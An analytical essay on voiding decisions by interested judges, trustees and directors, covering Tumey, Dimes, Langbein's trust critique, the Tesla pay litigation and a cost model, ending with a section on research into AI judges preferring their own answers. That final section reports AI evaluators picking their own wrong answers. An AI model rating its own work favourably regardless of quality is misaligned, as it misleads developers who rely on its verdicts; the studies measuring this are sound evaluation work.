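American courts usually let a conviction stand despite a constitutional error at trial if the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the error was harmless. A *structural error*, such as trial by a biased judge, requires reversal without proof of harm.

The leading case is *Tumey v Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, a village mayor convicted Ed Tumey of possessing alcohol and fined him $100. The mayor also received $12 in costs, which he would not have received for an acquittal. Ohio argued that the evidence clearly proved Tumey's guilt and that $100 was the minimum fine, so he had nothing to complain about. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that Tumey had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him. It asked whether the arrangement would tempt an average person in the mayor's position, so Tumey did not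 have to prove that this mayor had given in.

In *Edwards v Balisok* (1997), the Court repeated that a defendant tried by a partial judge is entitled to have his conviction set aside, no matter how strong the evidence. The case concerned a prisoner who had lost time off his sentence after a disciplinary hearing. He sued for damages, claiming that the hearing officer was biased and had concealed witness statements in his favour. He lost, partly because the rule was so strict. If his claim was true, the punishment was invalid, and the Court held that he had to get it overturned before he could sue.

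*Williams v Pennsylvania* (2016) extended the rule to a judge whose vote may have made no difference. As district attorney, Ronald Castille had approved seeking the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Almost thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he joined his colleagues in reinstating Williams's death sentence. The state argued that his vote had not been decisive. The US Supreme Court replied that judges deliberate in private and try to persuade one another, so nobody could tell how much he had influenced the others. It ordered the Pennsylvania court to reconsider the case without him.

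The Court has been more flexible about reopening civil judgments. In *Liljeberg v Health Services Acquisition Corp* (1988), a federal judge had decided who owned a company that planned to build a hospital. He was a trustee of a university that hoped to sell land for the hospital, and he ruled for the side that was negotiating with the university. Like Cottenham, he had forgotten about his interest. The losing side discovered that interest only after the judgment was final.

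The Court held that the judge had broken a federal statute on the disqualification of judges, but that this did not automatically cancel the judgment. Courts should first weigh the risk of injustice to the parties, the risk of encouraging injustice in other cases, and the risk to public confidence. The justices voted five to four to set the judgment aside. The majority also considered the merits, noting that an appeal judge's analysis suggested a fresh decision was less likely to be unfair than keeping the old one.

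*Liljeberg* is consistent with *Tumey* because it applied a statute to a final civil judgment, while *Tumey* applied the Constitution to a criminal conviction. But *Liljeberg* shows that courts can take a judge's interest seriously and still consider the consequences of voiding the decision.

### Reasons that concern the truth of the decision

One reason not to review a biased judge's decision on its merits is that the judge has shaped the evidence the reviewers would use. A trial judge decides which evidence to admit, which questions lawyers may ask and which witnesses to believe. An appeal court reading the transcript may be like the engineer who saw three passed tests that the inspector had picked from ten.

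The judge may also hold the evidence of bias. Lannon first swore that he had not been advising his father, then corrected himself a week later after finding a draft of the letter in his files. Lord Denning said that without this letter and other new material he wouldn't have thought it right to interfere. When a judge influences colleagues in private, as the Supreme Court feared in *Williams*, there may be no record.

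This argument is strong for trials with disputed witnesses but weak for questions of law. The Lords could read the canal Act as well as Cottenham could, so his interest didn't prevent them from assessing the merits. The argument also doesn't explain *Sussex Justices* very well, since there is no sign that the deputy clerk controlled what the magistrates heard.

A related reason is that appeal courts defer to trial judges on questions of fact. They usually ask whether a reasonable judge could have made the finding, not whether it was correct. Suppose that in 100 closely balanced disputes an honest judge would find for the company in 50, and a biased judge finds for it in all 100. If a reasonable judge could have made each finding, an appeal court will see no mistake in any of them and uphold all 100, even though bias changed the result in half.

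In *Lannon*, the landlords alleged legal errors as well as bias. The Court of Appeal found the rents startling but rejected the claim of legal error, because committees could use their own knowledge of local rents and did not have to accept any expert's figure. So if the committee had been biased, an ordinary appeal on the law would not have corrected the rents.

Appeal judges who learn that a trial judge was biased could decide the facts themselves instead of deferring to that judge's findings. This works when the evidence is mostly documents. But when the case turns on whether a witness was lying, the appeal judges would have to hear the witness, and they would then be holding a new trial, which is roughly what automatic voiding provides.

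### Deterrence, fairness and public confidence

Voiding correct decisions by interested judges can also make future decisions more accurate, because it deters judges from hearing cases in which they have an interest. If courts kept every correct decision by an interested judge, such judges would have less reason to step aside. Suppose that four in five of their decisions would survive a review of the merits. A judge whose interest was discovered would then face only a one in five chance of having the decision voided, whereas automatic voiding makes that certain.

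It is unclear how much voiding decisions deters judges. Cottenham had forgotten that he owned the shares, and nobody can be deterred from doing something they don't know they are doing, though the rule may encourage judges to keep better track of their investments. Voiding a decision also mostly burdens the winning party, who has to pay for another hearing and may have done nothing wrong. Disciplining the judge would put the burden on the person responsible. But courts can't discipline an honest judge very severely for forgetting a shareholding, and voiding the decision doesn't require proof of bad faith.

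Courts also have to discourage parties from holding back objections. Suppose a defendant has an even chance of acquittal at any trial and knows that the clerk has a conflict of interest. If he can keep quiet and still have a conviction voided later, he gets a second trial if he loses the first, and his probability of acquittal rises from 50% to 75%. The King's Bench Division therefore said that it would have let the conviction stand if McCarthy's solicitor had known about the clerk and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal. The magistrates thought he had known, but the court was satisfied that he had not given up the objection. This exception is hard to reconcile with the idea that only appearances matter, since the public sees the same thing whether or not the solicitor knew. It makes more sense if the right to object belongs to the defendant, who can give it up.

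Courts also void these decisions because a party is entitled to an impartial hearing, whether or not it would change the result. An election official who refuses to count a vote wrongs the voter even if her candidate would have lost anyway. Similarly, Tumey could complain that his judge had been paid to convict him, even if he was guilty. His complaint doesn't depend on whether the verdict was correct, so strong evidence of guilt doesn't defeat it.

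Anyone defending this rule has to explain why the remedy is a new hearing rather than an apology or compensation. The best answer is probably that a new hearing gives the party the impartial decision he was entitled to, so it matters whether he has already had one. Dimes got an impartial decision from the House of Lords on the order that Cottenham had affirmed, so sending him back to repeat the earlier appeal would have achieved little. American criminal cases are stricter. In *Ward v Village of Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a defendant was entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial, even if he could get a fresh trial later.

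The last reason is public confidence. Lord Denning thought that justice depends on it, and that people lose it when they think the judge was biased. This reason, like the party's entitlement, applies to correct decisions as well as wrong ones, but unlike the entitlement it depends on a prediction about how the public will react. The judges in these cases offered no evidence for that prediction. People might also lose confidence in courts that release an obviously guilty defendant because of who was in the room.

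How much the imagined member of the public knows also matters. Someone who knew about the clerk's firm but not about the magistrates' affidavit would reasonably suspect McCarthy's conviction. Hewart had read the affidavit and believed it. A reasonable observer who also believed it would have little left to suspect. One sensible answer is that the public can't check what happened in private, and that magistrates may not notice what influences them. But this answer turns an argument about appearances back into an argument about whether the verdict was sound.

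English judges have disagreed about whether to test for the likelihood of bias or the appearance of it. Lord Justice Devlin said in a 1960 licensing case that the court should ask whether there was a real likelihood of bias, not what impression the public might get. He thought the two tests gave different answers in that case. In *Lannon*, Edmund Davies would not let a decision stand if there was reasonable suspicion of bias. The modern English test considers both probability and appearances, asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias.

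### A new hearing, not the opposite verdict

A court that voids a decision for bias does not normally reverse the result. The Court of Appeal didn't set the rents the landlords wanted. The House of Lords didn't declare Pinochet immune, but ordered a rehearing by different judges, partly because the other four judges had already expressed a view. McCarthy may have done better, since the report of his case mentions no order for a second trial.

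Whether a new hearing makes a correct decision more likely depends on how much the bias harmed the first one. Suppose biased judges decide 70 of 100 cases correctly, and impartial judges would decide 90% correctly. If the impartial judges' mistakes are unrelated to the earlier ones, rehearing all 100 cases will correct 27 of the 30 wrong decisions and replace 7 of the 70 right ones with wrong ones. The number of correct decisions rises from 70 to 90. Leaving the 70 right decisions alone would be better still, but courts don't know which ones they are when they order the new hearings.

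Now suppose the first judges had an interest that didn't affect them, so they also got 90 right. The new hearings correct 9 of the 10 wrong decisions and spoil 9 of the 90 right ones. The total stays at 90, and everyone has paid for a second hearing. So accuracy alone can't justify voiding a decision when the court is confident that the interest had no effect, as the courts were in *Dimes* and *Sussex Justices*. The case for voiding must then rest on deterrence, the party's entitlement or public confidence.

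### Cost, finality and necessity

Rehearing a case takes time and money. The rent committee in *Lannon* sat for three or four days. The Divisional Court then spent four days on the case, the Court of Appeal spent about as long, and a new committee had to start again. In criminal cases, witnesses may die or forget what they saw between the two trials, so the second trial can be less accurate than the first even with a better judge.

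Leaving people unsure whether a decision will last also does harm. Courts limit this harm by treating many decisions as voidable and by refusing to hear objections that a party knowingly gave up. Under *Liljeberg*, they can also weigh the consequences before voiding a final judgment. That seems reasonable for an old civil judgment on which people have relied in good faith. It is harder to accept when someone is still in prison, because he would stay there to give everyone else certainty.

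Sometimes there is no disinterested judge to hold a new hearing. Under the *rule of necessity*, an interested judge may act if otherwise nobody could. In *Dimes* itself, the Lord Chancellor had to enrol the Vice-Chancellor's order, which meant entering it formally in the court's records, before Dimes could appeal against it. Cottenham did this, and the House of Lords held that the enrolment was valid despite his shares. Otherwise the rule against interested judges would have stopped Dimes from appealing to disinterested ones. In *United States v Will* (1980), the American Supreme Court decided a dispute about federal judges' pay, because every federal judge had the same interest in it.

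Necessity justifies letting the judge act, but it does not make the judge's decision better evidence. A ruling by judges on their own salaries deserves as much suspicion as any other decision by an interested judge, and readers should look closely at the reasons. The rule does show that courts can set aside the right to a disinterested judge when insisting on it would leave people with no judge at all.

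### Whether a fair hearing would have ended the same way

The most direct objection to automatic voiding is that a court shouldn't order a new hearing if it already knows how that hearing will end. The British Parliament partly accepted this in 2015, when it added section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. The section applies to judicial review, in which the High Court in England and Wales examines whether decisions by public bodies and lower courts were lawful. The High Court must refuse a remedy if it appears highly likely that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the conduct complained of, though it may disregard this requirement for reasons of exceptional public interest. Judges could already refuse a remedy when the result was inevitable, and the change made refusal easier.

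The section contains no exception for bias. Read literally, it would probably reverse the result in *Sussex Justices*. The complaint was about the clerk's presence, and the court accepted that he had said nothing, so it is highly likely that the magistrates would have convicted McCarthy if the clerk had stayed outside. In *Lannon*, by contrast, nobody could be confident that a committee with another chairman would have set rents below the tenants' own offers. The section would not apply to *Dimes* because that case was an appeal in a private lawsuit.

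Judges arguably should not read the section so literally in bias cases. To decide what an impartial body would have done, the High Court has to form its own view of the merits, often from a record made by the body suspected of bias. If the decision depended on judgment or on which witness to believe, the court can rarely be sure enough of what an impartial body would have decided. But if the law allowed only one answer, the bias could not have changed it, and the section's wording seems to require the court to refuse a remedy. A judge who thought that public confidence still required a remedy could rely on the exception for exceptional public interest, but doing so in every bias case would make the exception routine.

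The classic warning against this kind of prediction is in *John v Rees* (1969), a dispute within a local Labour Party. Mr Justice Megarry, who was discussing the right to be heard rather than bias, said that the law is full of "open and shut cases which, somehow, were not", and of charges that seemed unanswerable but were answered. He also mentioned the resentment people feel when a decision goes against them and they had no chance to influence it.

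Megarry didn't say how often apparently hopeless cases succeed, so his warning supports a high standard of certainty, not a complete ban on asking whether a fair hearing would have changed the result. Rehearings after bias cases give mixed evidence on whether results can be predicted. Dimes lost again. Pinochet also lost again, this time by six votes to one, but the second panel allowed his extradition only for torture committed after late 1988, which removed most of the charges. Someone who had correctly predicted that he would lose again would still have been wrong about much of the result.

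A court could instead require the side defending the decision to prove that an impartial judge would have reached it, much as some rules let a trustee with a conflict of interest prove that a deal was fair. This proof would be easier in a case like *Dimes*, where the parties disputed the meaning of an Act, than in a case like *Williams*, where it would have to include what one judge said to the others in private.

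## Where bias only shifts the burden of proof

Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires the side defending a conflicted decision to prove its case. A director with a personal stake in a deal he makes for his company can keep the deal if he proves that it was fair. Trust law has traditionally been stricter. If a trustee, who manages property for other people, makes a deal with the trust, a court can undo it even if everyone agrees that the price was fair.

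### The no further inquiry rule

Suppose a trustee has to sell a house that belongs to the trust, and buys it herself for £300,000, its full market value. Under the *no further inquiry rule*, the beneficiaries can undo the sale just by showing that she was the buyer. The court won't hear evidence about the price. John Langbein's *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005) quotes an Ohio court, which explained in 1875 that judges cancel such deals "not because there is fraud, but because there may be fraud". The sale is voidable, like Lord Cottenham's decree, but only the beneficiaries can have it undone.

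The beneficiaries can also wait to see what happens to the price. Suppose the house is equally likely to be worth £390,000 or £210,000 after a few years. If its value has risen, they can return the trustee's £300,000 and take back a house worth £90,000 more. If it has fallen, they can let the sale stand. Ignoring interest, rent and time limits, this choice is worth an average of £45,000 to them, at the expense of a trustee who paid the full price. A sensible trustee therefore won't buy the house, which is what judges want.

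Trustees can avoid the rule in three main ways. The person who sets up the trust can permit the deal in advance. The beneficiaries can consent, if they know the important facts and the terms are fair. Or a court can approve the deal beforehand, after asking whether it is in the beneficiaries' best interest.

Langbein finds court approval especially revealing because it means judges already examine the merits of conflicted deals. But the timing of that review may matter. Before a sale, the beneficiaries can suggest other buyers, and the judge can refuse permission with little disruption. Five years after a sale, the trustee has long had the house, and witnesses may have forgotten what other offers were available.

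### Langbein's case for hearing the trustee

Langbein, a legal historian at Yale, traces the rule to a time when judges were bad at finding out what had happened. It became strict in the English Court of Chancery around 1800. Witnesses there answered questions that lawyers had written in advance, only once and without effective cross-examination. Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, said in 1803 that no court could establish the truth about most of these transactions, however honest they were. Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law", after Dickens's novel about an endless Chancery case.

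Judges now have much better evidence, because lawyers can cross-examine the trustee and demand her documents. Professional trustees also keep detailed records, and courts resolve doubts against a trustee whose accounts are poor. Langbein admits that records won't reveal every irregularity, and that amateur trustees have improved less. He also questions the logic of the original argument, which would ignore the evidence about a trustee who hid nothing because other trustees may hide what they did.

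He thinks the rule also discourages trustees from helping. In a New York case, *In re Kilmer's Will* (1946), an investor offered to buy a commercial site from an estate. One of the executors, Ely, thought the Woolworth company might pay more. The others agreed to wait on the condition that Ely would buy the site himself, at the investor's price, if both buyers fell through. Both did, and Ely had to buy it. Years later some of the beneficiaries got the sale undone, although the judge accepted that the price was fair and that everyone had acted in good faith. The judge worried that a less honest executor might copy the arrangement.

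*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) was harsher still. Two people acting for a trust worked out how to reorganise a company in which the trust held about a quarter of the shares. The trust declined to buy the extra shares the plan required, so the two bought them with their own money. The plan made a profit for every shareholder, including the trust, but the House of Lords still made them hand over the profit on their own shares, though it allowed generous payment to the solicitor who led the work.

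Another of Langbein's examples is less convincing. In an Illinois case from 1955, a landowner died fifteen days before the planting season. Her trustee, Colbrook, who had been renting her farmland, renewed his own lease for a year. The court gave his profit from the crop to the trust. Langbein takes the case to mean that Colbrook should have left the land unused, which assumes that nobody else would have rented it. Colbrook argued that good tenants were not always available at short notice, but he had little reason to look for one because he wanted the lease himself.

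These cases show that the rule sometimes punishes people who helped the beneficiaries, but not how often. The law reports don't include trustees the rule deterred from cheating, or those it deterred from making the trust a good offer.

Langbein would keep the presumption against a trustee's conflicted deal but let her rebut it by proving that she made the deal prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest. She would also have to disclose the important facts in advance. Langbein would still ban some conflicts outright, such as athletes betting on their own team's performance, because the temptation is strong and cheating is hard to detect.

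### Whether anyone would challenge a bad deal

The law professor Melanie Leslie (2005), who compares the duties of trustees with those of company directors, is less confident than Langbein that anyone would keep a trustee honest. Langbein relies partly on the lawyers who draft trusts, since they deal with the same banks and trust companies repeatedly and know which ones behave well. According to Langbein, Leslie fears that these lawyers would have a conflict of interest too, because they hope for more business from the same firms and will want to keep them happy.

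This matters because beneficiaries are often poorly placed to watch a trustee. Some are children, some are not yet born, and others have too little money at stake to justify a lawsuit. A beneficiary only has to find out who bought the house under the strict rule, but under Langbein's she could face a long dispute about what it was worth.

Langbein replies that beneficiaries have the same difficulty with a careless trustee, and courts still hear that trustee's defence. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a careless trustee gains nothing from her mistakes and has less reason to hide them. He has a better answer to the problem of cost. If the trustee could sensibly have asked a court to approve the deal first and didn't, he would make her pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal expenses. That would encourage trustees to seek approval while the deal can still be stopped, but it wouldn't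 help a beneficiary who never learns about the deal.

### Entire fairness

Company law began with much the same rule as trust law, so a company could undo a deal with one of its directors. Company law gave up this rule during the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Directors are often a company's suppliers, lenders or customers, and many of their deals with it benefit both sides.

In Delaware, interested directors and controlling stockholders may have to prove *entire fairness*. *Weinberger v UOP* (1983) divides this into fair dealing, which concerns how the parties reached the deal, and fair price. The process matters partly because it is evidence about the price. For example, there is no reference figure for a chief executive's salary, but hard bargaining between independent people is a good sign that the result is reasonable.

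The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. If the bridge inspector who showed only three passed tests has to prove that the bridge is safe, she loses unless she produces the full record. Shifting the burden therefore deals with some of the concealment that worried the judges who made the trust rule, but it won't help if she can produce a full record that is false.

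The burden can also shift back to the challenger, who may have to prove that the deal was unfair if a properly functioning committee of independent directors or a fully informed majority of the other stockholders approves it. Under the *MFW* framework, which judges developed for deals with controlling stockholders, a company could usually avoid entire fairness review by arranging for both approvals before price negotiations began.

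Trusts have fewer of these safeguards. American trusts usually have a single trustee, so there may be no disinterested colleague to approve a deal. Shareholders who distrust a public company's directors can sell, though perhaps at a loss, but beneficiaries usually can't leave. Langbein accepts that success in company law doesn't settle what trust law should do.

### Elon Musk's 2018 pay award

The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) ended a long dispute over what Tesla promised to pay Elon Musk, its chief executive. In January 2018 six of Tesla's directors approved a twelve-stage pay plan, while Musk and his brother stayed out of the meeting. At each stage, Musk would earn options to buy 1% of Tesla's stock if the company met one target for its market value and another for its revenue or earnings. The market-value targets ran from $100 billion to $650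 billion. In March the stockholders approved the plan with 73% of the votes cast, excluding the Musk brothers' shares.

A stockholder, Richard Tornetta, sued that June on Tesla's behalf. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, held a five-day trial in November 2022. The court first had to decide whether Musk controlled the deal. He held only 21.9% of the voting power, but the court found that he had controlled the negotiations over his own pay. He set the timetable, and there was no evidence that the board had bargained with him over the size of the award. The directors hadn't compared it with pay at similar companies. They said no similar company existed, but the court thought an extraordinary award made the comparison more important.

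The defendants therefore had to prove entire fairness. They couldn't shift the burden to Tornetta, because the committee that approved the pay package wasn't independent and the stockholders hadn't received important information about the directors' conflicts and the flaws in the process. In 2024 the court ruled that the defendants had failed to prove the package fair, and cancelled all of it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of CEO Compensation Package* (2025) values the package at $55.8 billion.

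By then Musk had met all the targets, but this didn't show that Tesla had needed to offer him so much. His existing shares gained over $10 billion for every $50 billion rise in Tesla's value, so he might have worked as hard for less.

Tesla then asked its stockholders to approve the award again, sending them a copy of the judgment against it. Holders of a majority of the disinterested shares voted in favour in June 2024. The Court of Chancery refused to change its decision, saying no Delaware court had let defendants use a post-trial vote to reverse the result. It also found Tesla's new explanation to stockholders misleading.

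The second vote was probably better informed than the first, but by then Musk had already done the work, and Tesla had warned stockholders that a replacement package could lead to an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. Their vote is therefore better evidence that they wanted to keep the deal in 2024 than that it had been fair in 2018.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated Musk's Tesla pay award. The justices had "varying views" on whether the defendants were liable, so they decided only whether cancelling the award was the right remedy. They held that it wasn't, because cancellation has to put both sides back roughly where they started, and nobody could give Musk back six years of work. The gains on his existing shares didn't count as payment for that work, because they weren't what Tesla had promised him for it.

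The justices also disagreed with the Court of Chancery about who had to propose a smaller award. The lower court had said it couldn't cancel only the unfair part because the defendants hadn't shown what a fair award would be. The Supreme Court held that Tornetta had to prove he was entitled to a remedy. The lack of evidence about what Musk's work was worth, which had counted against the defendants at trial, therefore counted against Tornetta on appeal. He had abandoned the alternatives to cancellation, so the court gave him $1 in nominal damages. Musk's award survived even though the defendants had never persuaded a court that it was fair.

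A claim for *disgorgement*, which makes a wrongdoer give up his gains, might have gone differently, because it doesn't require the court to put both sides back where they started. In the earlier case *Valeant Pharmaceuticals v Jerney*, a company's former president failed to prove that his $3 million bonus was fair and had to return all of it. But that bonus had little to do with future work, and the Supreme Court didn't say whether it would have made Musk give up his award if Tornetta had asked for disgorgement.

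Applying the no further inquiry rule to Musk's pay would still have left the problem of finding a remedy, because an employee can't take back his work the way a trustee can hand back a house. Even American trust law lets trustees charge reasonable fees, although those fees reduce what the beneficiaries receive.

Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas during the dispute. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk's 2018 Tesla Incentive Package*, Tesla's stockholders approved another plan in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, on the condition that Musk couldn't collect twice if the court restored the 2018 plan.

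### Delaware's 2025 change

While the Tesla appeal was under way, Delaware changed its law on interested transactions. Senate Bill 21, enacted in March 2025, created *safe harbours* for deals that receive certain approvals. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* describes these as approval by a special committee, a majority of the minority stockholders, or both, depending on the deal. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) explains that the Court of Chancery cannot cancel a qualifying deal or award damages over it.

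A safe harbour does more than shift the burden of proof. Under the older law, a stockholder could still challenge a deal that an independent committee had approved, though she might have to prove it was unfair. In a case covered by a safe harbour, the court asks whether the approval met the statutory conditions. If it did, she can't win damages by showing that the price was too high.

Cooley reports that many people saw the bill as an attempt to win back companies considering leaving Delaware. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) mentions concern about decisions such as *Match Group*, which had applied entire fairness to more deals with controlling stockholders. So the state had its own interest in the change.

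A stockholder soon challenged the law's constitutionality in *Rutledge v Clearway Energy*, and the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026. JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21 Safe Harbor* gives the main reasons, which are that the Court of Chancery can still hear claims that directors or controllers broke their duties, and that the legislature had expressly chosen to apply the law to earlier transactions. The judges were deciding whether the legislature had the power to make the change, so their ruling is not evidence that committees stop unfair deals.

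### When each rule costs less

Suppose that 20% of suspect decisions are wrong. A wrong decision that stands costs 100, redoing a decision costs 10, and reviewing one costs 2. Assume for now that redoing a decision always gives the right answer and that reviewers never reject a correct decision.

Automatic voiding, as with the judges' decisions in the earlier cases, costs 10 per decision, because somebody redoes every one. If reviewers catch a proportion *d* of the wrong decisions, the average cost of review is:

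2 + (0.2 × *d* × 10) + (0.2 × (1 − *d*) × 100) = 22 − 18*d*

The total cost of review includes the cost of reviewing, the cost of redoing the wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and the harm from those they miss. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong decisions, review costs 5.8 per decision, much less than voiding. If they catch 40%, it costs 14.8. Review and voiding cost the same when reviewers catch two thirds of the wrong decisions. Leaving every decision alone would cost 20, which is more than even the weaker review.

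The break-even point depends heavily on how many suspect decisions are wrong. Voiding costs 10 in every row of this table:

| Suspect decisions that are wrong | Cost if review catches 90% | Cost if review catches 40% | Share review must catch to match voiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9 | 8.4 | 22% |
| 20% | 5.8 | 14.8 | 67% |
| 40% | 9.6 | 27.6 | 89% |
| 60% | 13.4 | 40.4 | 96% |

Langbein's historical argument fits this calculation, because better evidence lets judges catch more of the bad deals. But it is hard to know what share they catch, since a reviewer who misses a mistake doesn't learn of it. Redoing a random sample of the decisions that passed review could help estimate that share.

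Reviewers also reject some right decisions. If they reject a quarter of them, redoing those decisions adds 2 to the average cost. Review that catches 90% of the wrong decisions then costs 7.8, still less than voiding, but the share it must catch to match voiding rises from 67% to 78%. Mistakes in redoing decisions lower that share. If reviewers reject no right decisions but 5% of redone decisions come out wrong, the average cost of redoing a decision, and so of voiding one, rises from 10 to 15, and review only has to catch 41% of the wrong decisions to match voiding.

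Voiding conflicted deals can be better than reviewing them because it deters people from making them. Suppose 100 people would make conflicted deals if courts reviewed them, but only 50 would if courts voided them all. Reviewing all 100, and catching 90% of the wrong ones, costs 580, while voiding the 50 costs 500. If disinterested people make the other 50 deals equally well, at no extra cost, voiding is cheaper. But some of the prevented deals would have been good, and if the average prevented deal would have been worth over 1.6 more than its replacement, review is cheaper.

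Lenient review may also tempt people to make worse deals. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong decisions, reviewing suspect decisions is cheaper than voiding them as long as fewer than about 42% are wrong.

The figures are based on a low review cost of 2, but the Tesla case lasted seven and a half years. If each review cost more than 6.2, voiding would be cheaper than review, even with reviewers who caught 90% of the wrong decisions. Under trust law, however, beneficiaries let many conflicted deals stand, which reduces the cost of the strict rule but also lets some bad deals survive.

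Delaware's safe harbours replace much of the court's review with approval by committees or stockholders, which should usually be quicker and cheaper. But a committee may catch fewer bad deals. Langbein cites the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg's warning that directors are unlikely to be as wary of a colleague as of an outsider. Halving the cost of review from 2 to 1 lowers the break-even point only from 67% to 61%, so a cheap committee must still stop most bad deals to be better than voiding.

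## How AI models' judgments of their own work compare with independent checks

A language model can review a decision faster and more cheaply than a court or a committee of directors. Developers use language models to mark tests, choose between draft answers and look for misuse, and the models often review their own work. Researchers can test an AI judge for bias by showing it thousands of cases, changing who wrote the answer and counting its mistakes, whereas nobody could rerun *Dimes* with a Lord Chancellor who owned no shares.

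### Why a preference for one's own answers isn't proof of bias

*Self-preference is* an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output above that of others. In the usual experiment, a researcher shows the judge a question and two unsigned answers, one of which the same model wrote earlier, and asks which is better. The simplest measure of self-preference is how often the judge picks its own answer. A high count doesn't prove bias, because the judge's answers may be better. A strong maths model comparing its answers with a weak model's should pick its own almost every time.

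With an answer key, researchers can compare how often the judge picks itself with how often it deserves to win. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, call the difference the judge's bias and split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of contests that the judge's own answer should win. Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer should win, and illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is how often it does so when that answer should lose. So the first part of the formula counts the contests in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, and the second counts those in which it wrongly rejects its own answer.

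Suppose Acc is 0.7, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. In 100 contests, the judge's votes would look like this:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better (70 contests) | 63 | 7 |
| The other answer is better (30 contests) | 12 | 18 |

In 100 contests, the judge picks its own work 75 times and should pick it 70 times, so its net bias is only 0.05. But it wrongly picks its own work in 12 of the 30 contests it should lose, or 40%. The net bias is small because the judge also wrongly rejects its own work in seven contests, which offsets seven of the 12 errors in its favour.

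That 40% is the judge's rate of *harmful self-preference*, which means preferring its own answer when that answer is worse. This rate matters more than the net figure to anyone relying on a particular verdict. A vote for its own answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and raises the probability that its answer is better from 70% to 84%. A vote for the other answer has a likelihood ratio of 6 in the other answer's favour, and lowers that probability from 70% to 28%. As with the paid inspector, a verdict against the judge's own interest is stronger evidence than one in its favour.

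Even the rate of harmful self-preference can be misleading. A judge that chose by coin toss would pick itself in half of the contests it should lose, despite having no preference for itself. Its net bias would depend only on how good its answers were, and would be +0.2 if it deserved to win 30% of the contests and −0.2 if it deserved to win 70%.

### Judges that stand by their mistakes

Much of this research starts from *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which used tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems, a large set of multiple-choice questions called MMLU, and short programming exercises. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. Because the order of two answers can affect the verdict, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts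 counted as a tie. The study measured accuracy only on pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. They also chose their own answers more often, and were mostly right to do so. When the largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B, chose its own maths answer in these contests, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

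But when the model's own maths answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, it did so 73% of the time. On both, the stronger models made fewer mistakes than the weaker ones but were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong.

The 97% and the 86% are compatible because Qwen's answer was rarely the wrong one. If Qwen always picked its own answer when that answer was right, the two figures imply that its answer should have won about 96% of the contests. A reader who knew only which answer was Qwen's could then be about 96% confident in it. Qwen's vote for itself would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.86, or 1.16, and would raise that confidence from 96.0% to 96.6%, so almost all of the confidence would come from how good Qwen is at maths.

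### Whether the judge would accept anyone's mistake

An AI model judging answers might pick its own wrong answer because it favours its own work or because it can't solve the problem. If it calculated 14 when the correct answer was 12, it may choose 14 over 12 again, no matter who wrote the 14.

Roytburg and colleagues separate the two explanations with a control. They take a comparison that the judge's own answer should lose, replace that wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and ask the judge again, keeping the opponent's answer the same. If the problem is merely hard for the judge, it should choose the substitute about as often as its own answer, so they count as self-preference only how much more often it chooses its own.

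They applied this control while repeating four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original methods had measured. In 44% of the experiments, the judges showed no excess preference for their own wrong answers, or preferred the substitutes.

The average covers very different results, as these examples show. The third column is the second minus the excess that Roytburg and colleagues report.

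| Judge and task | Preference for its own wrong answer | Preference for another model's wrong answer | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

For Qwen2.5-72B, about a third of the original effect remains after the control, though an average that includes judges with negative scores can hide this. The maths result is based on only 20 wrong answers, but the MMLU result, based on 50, is similar. The control also changes which models appear most biased. On one set of everyday instructions, the judge that had seemed the most biased became the second least biased.

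The method has weaknesses. Another model's wrong answer may be less convincing than the judge's own, although the results held when both models had made the same mistake. For summaries and other tasks without an answer key, different AI models decided which answer was better, and they may have their own biases.

The two studies also give different raw figures for Qwen2.5-72B on the same set of maths problems, 86% and 54%. Part of the gap may be because Chen and colleagues counted verdicts, whereas Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probability that the model assigned to each vote. Chen and colleagues also found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out long reasoning before the verdict. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit from such reasoning, and the Qwen models seemed to get worse.

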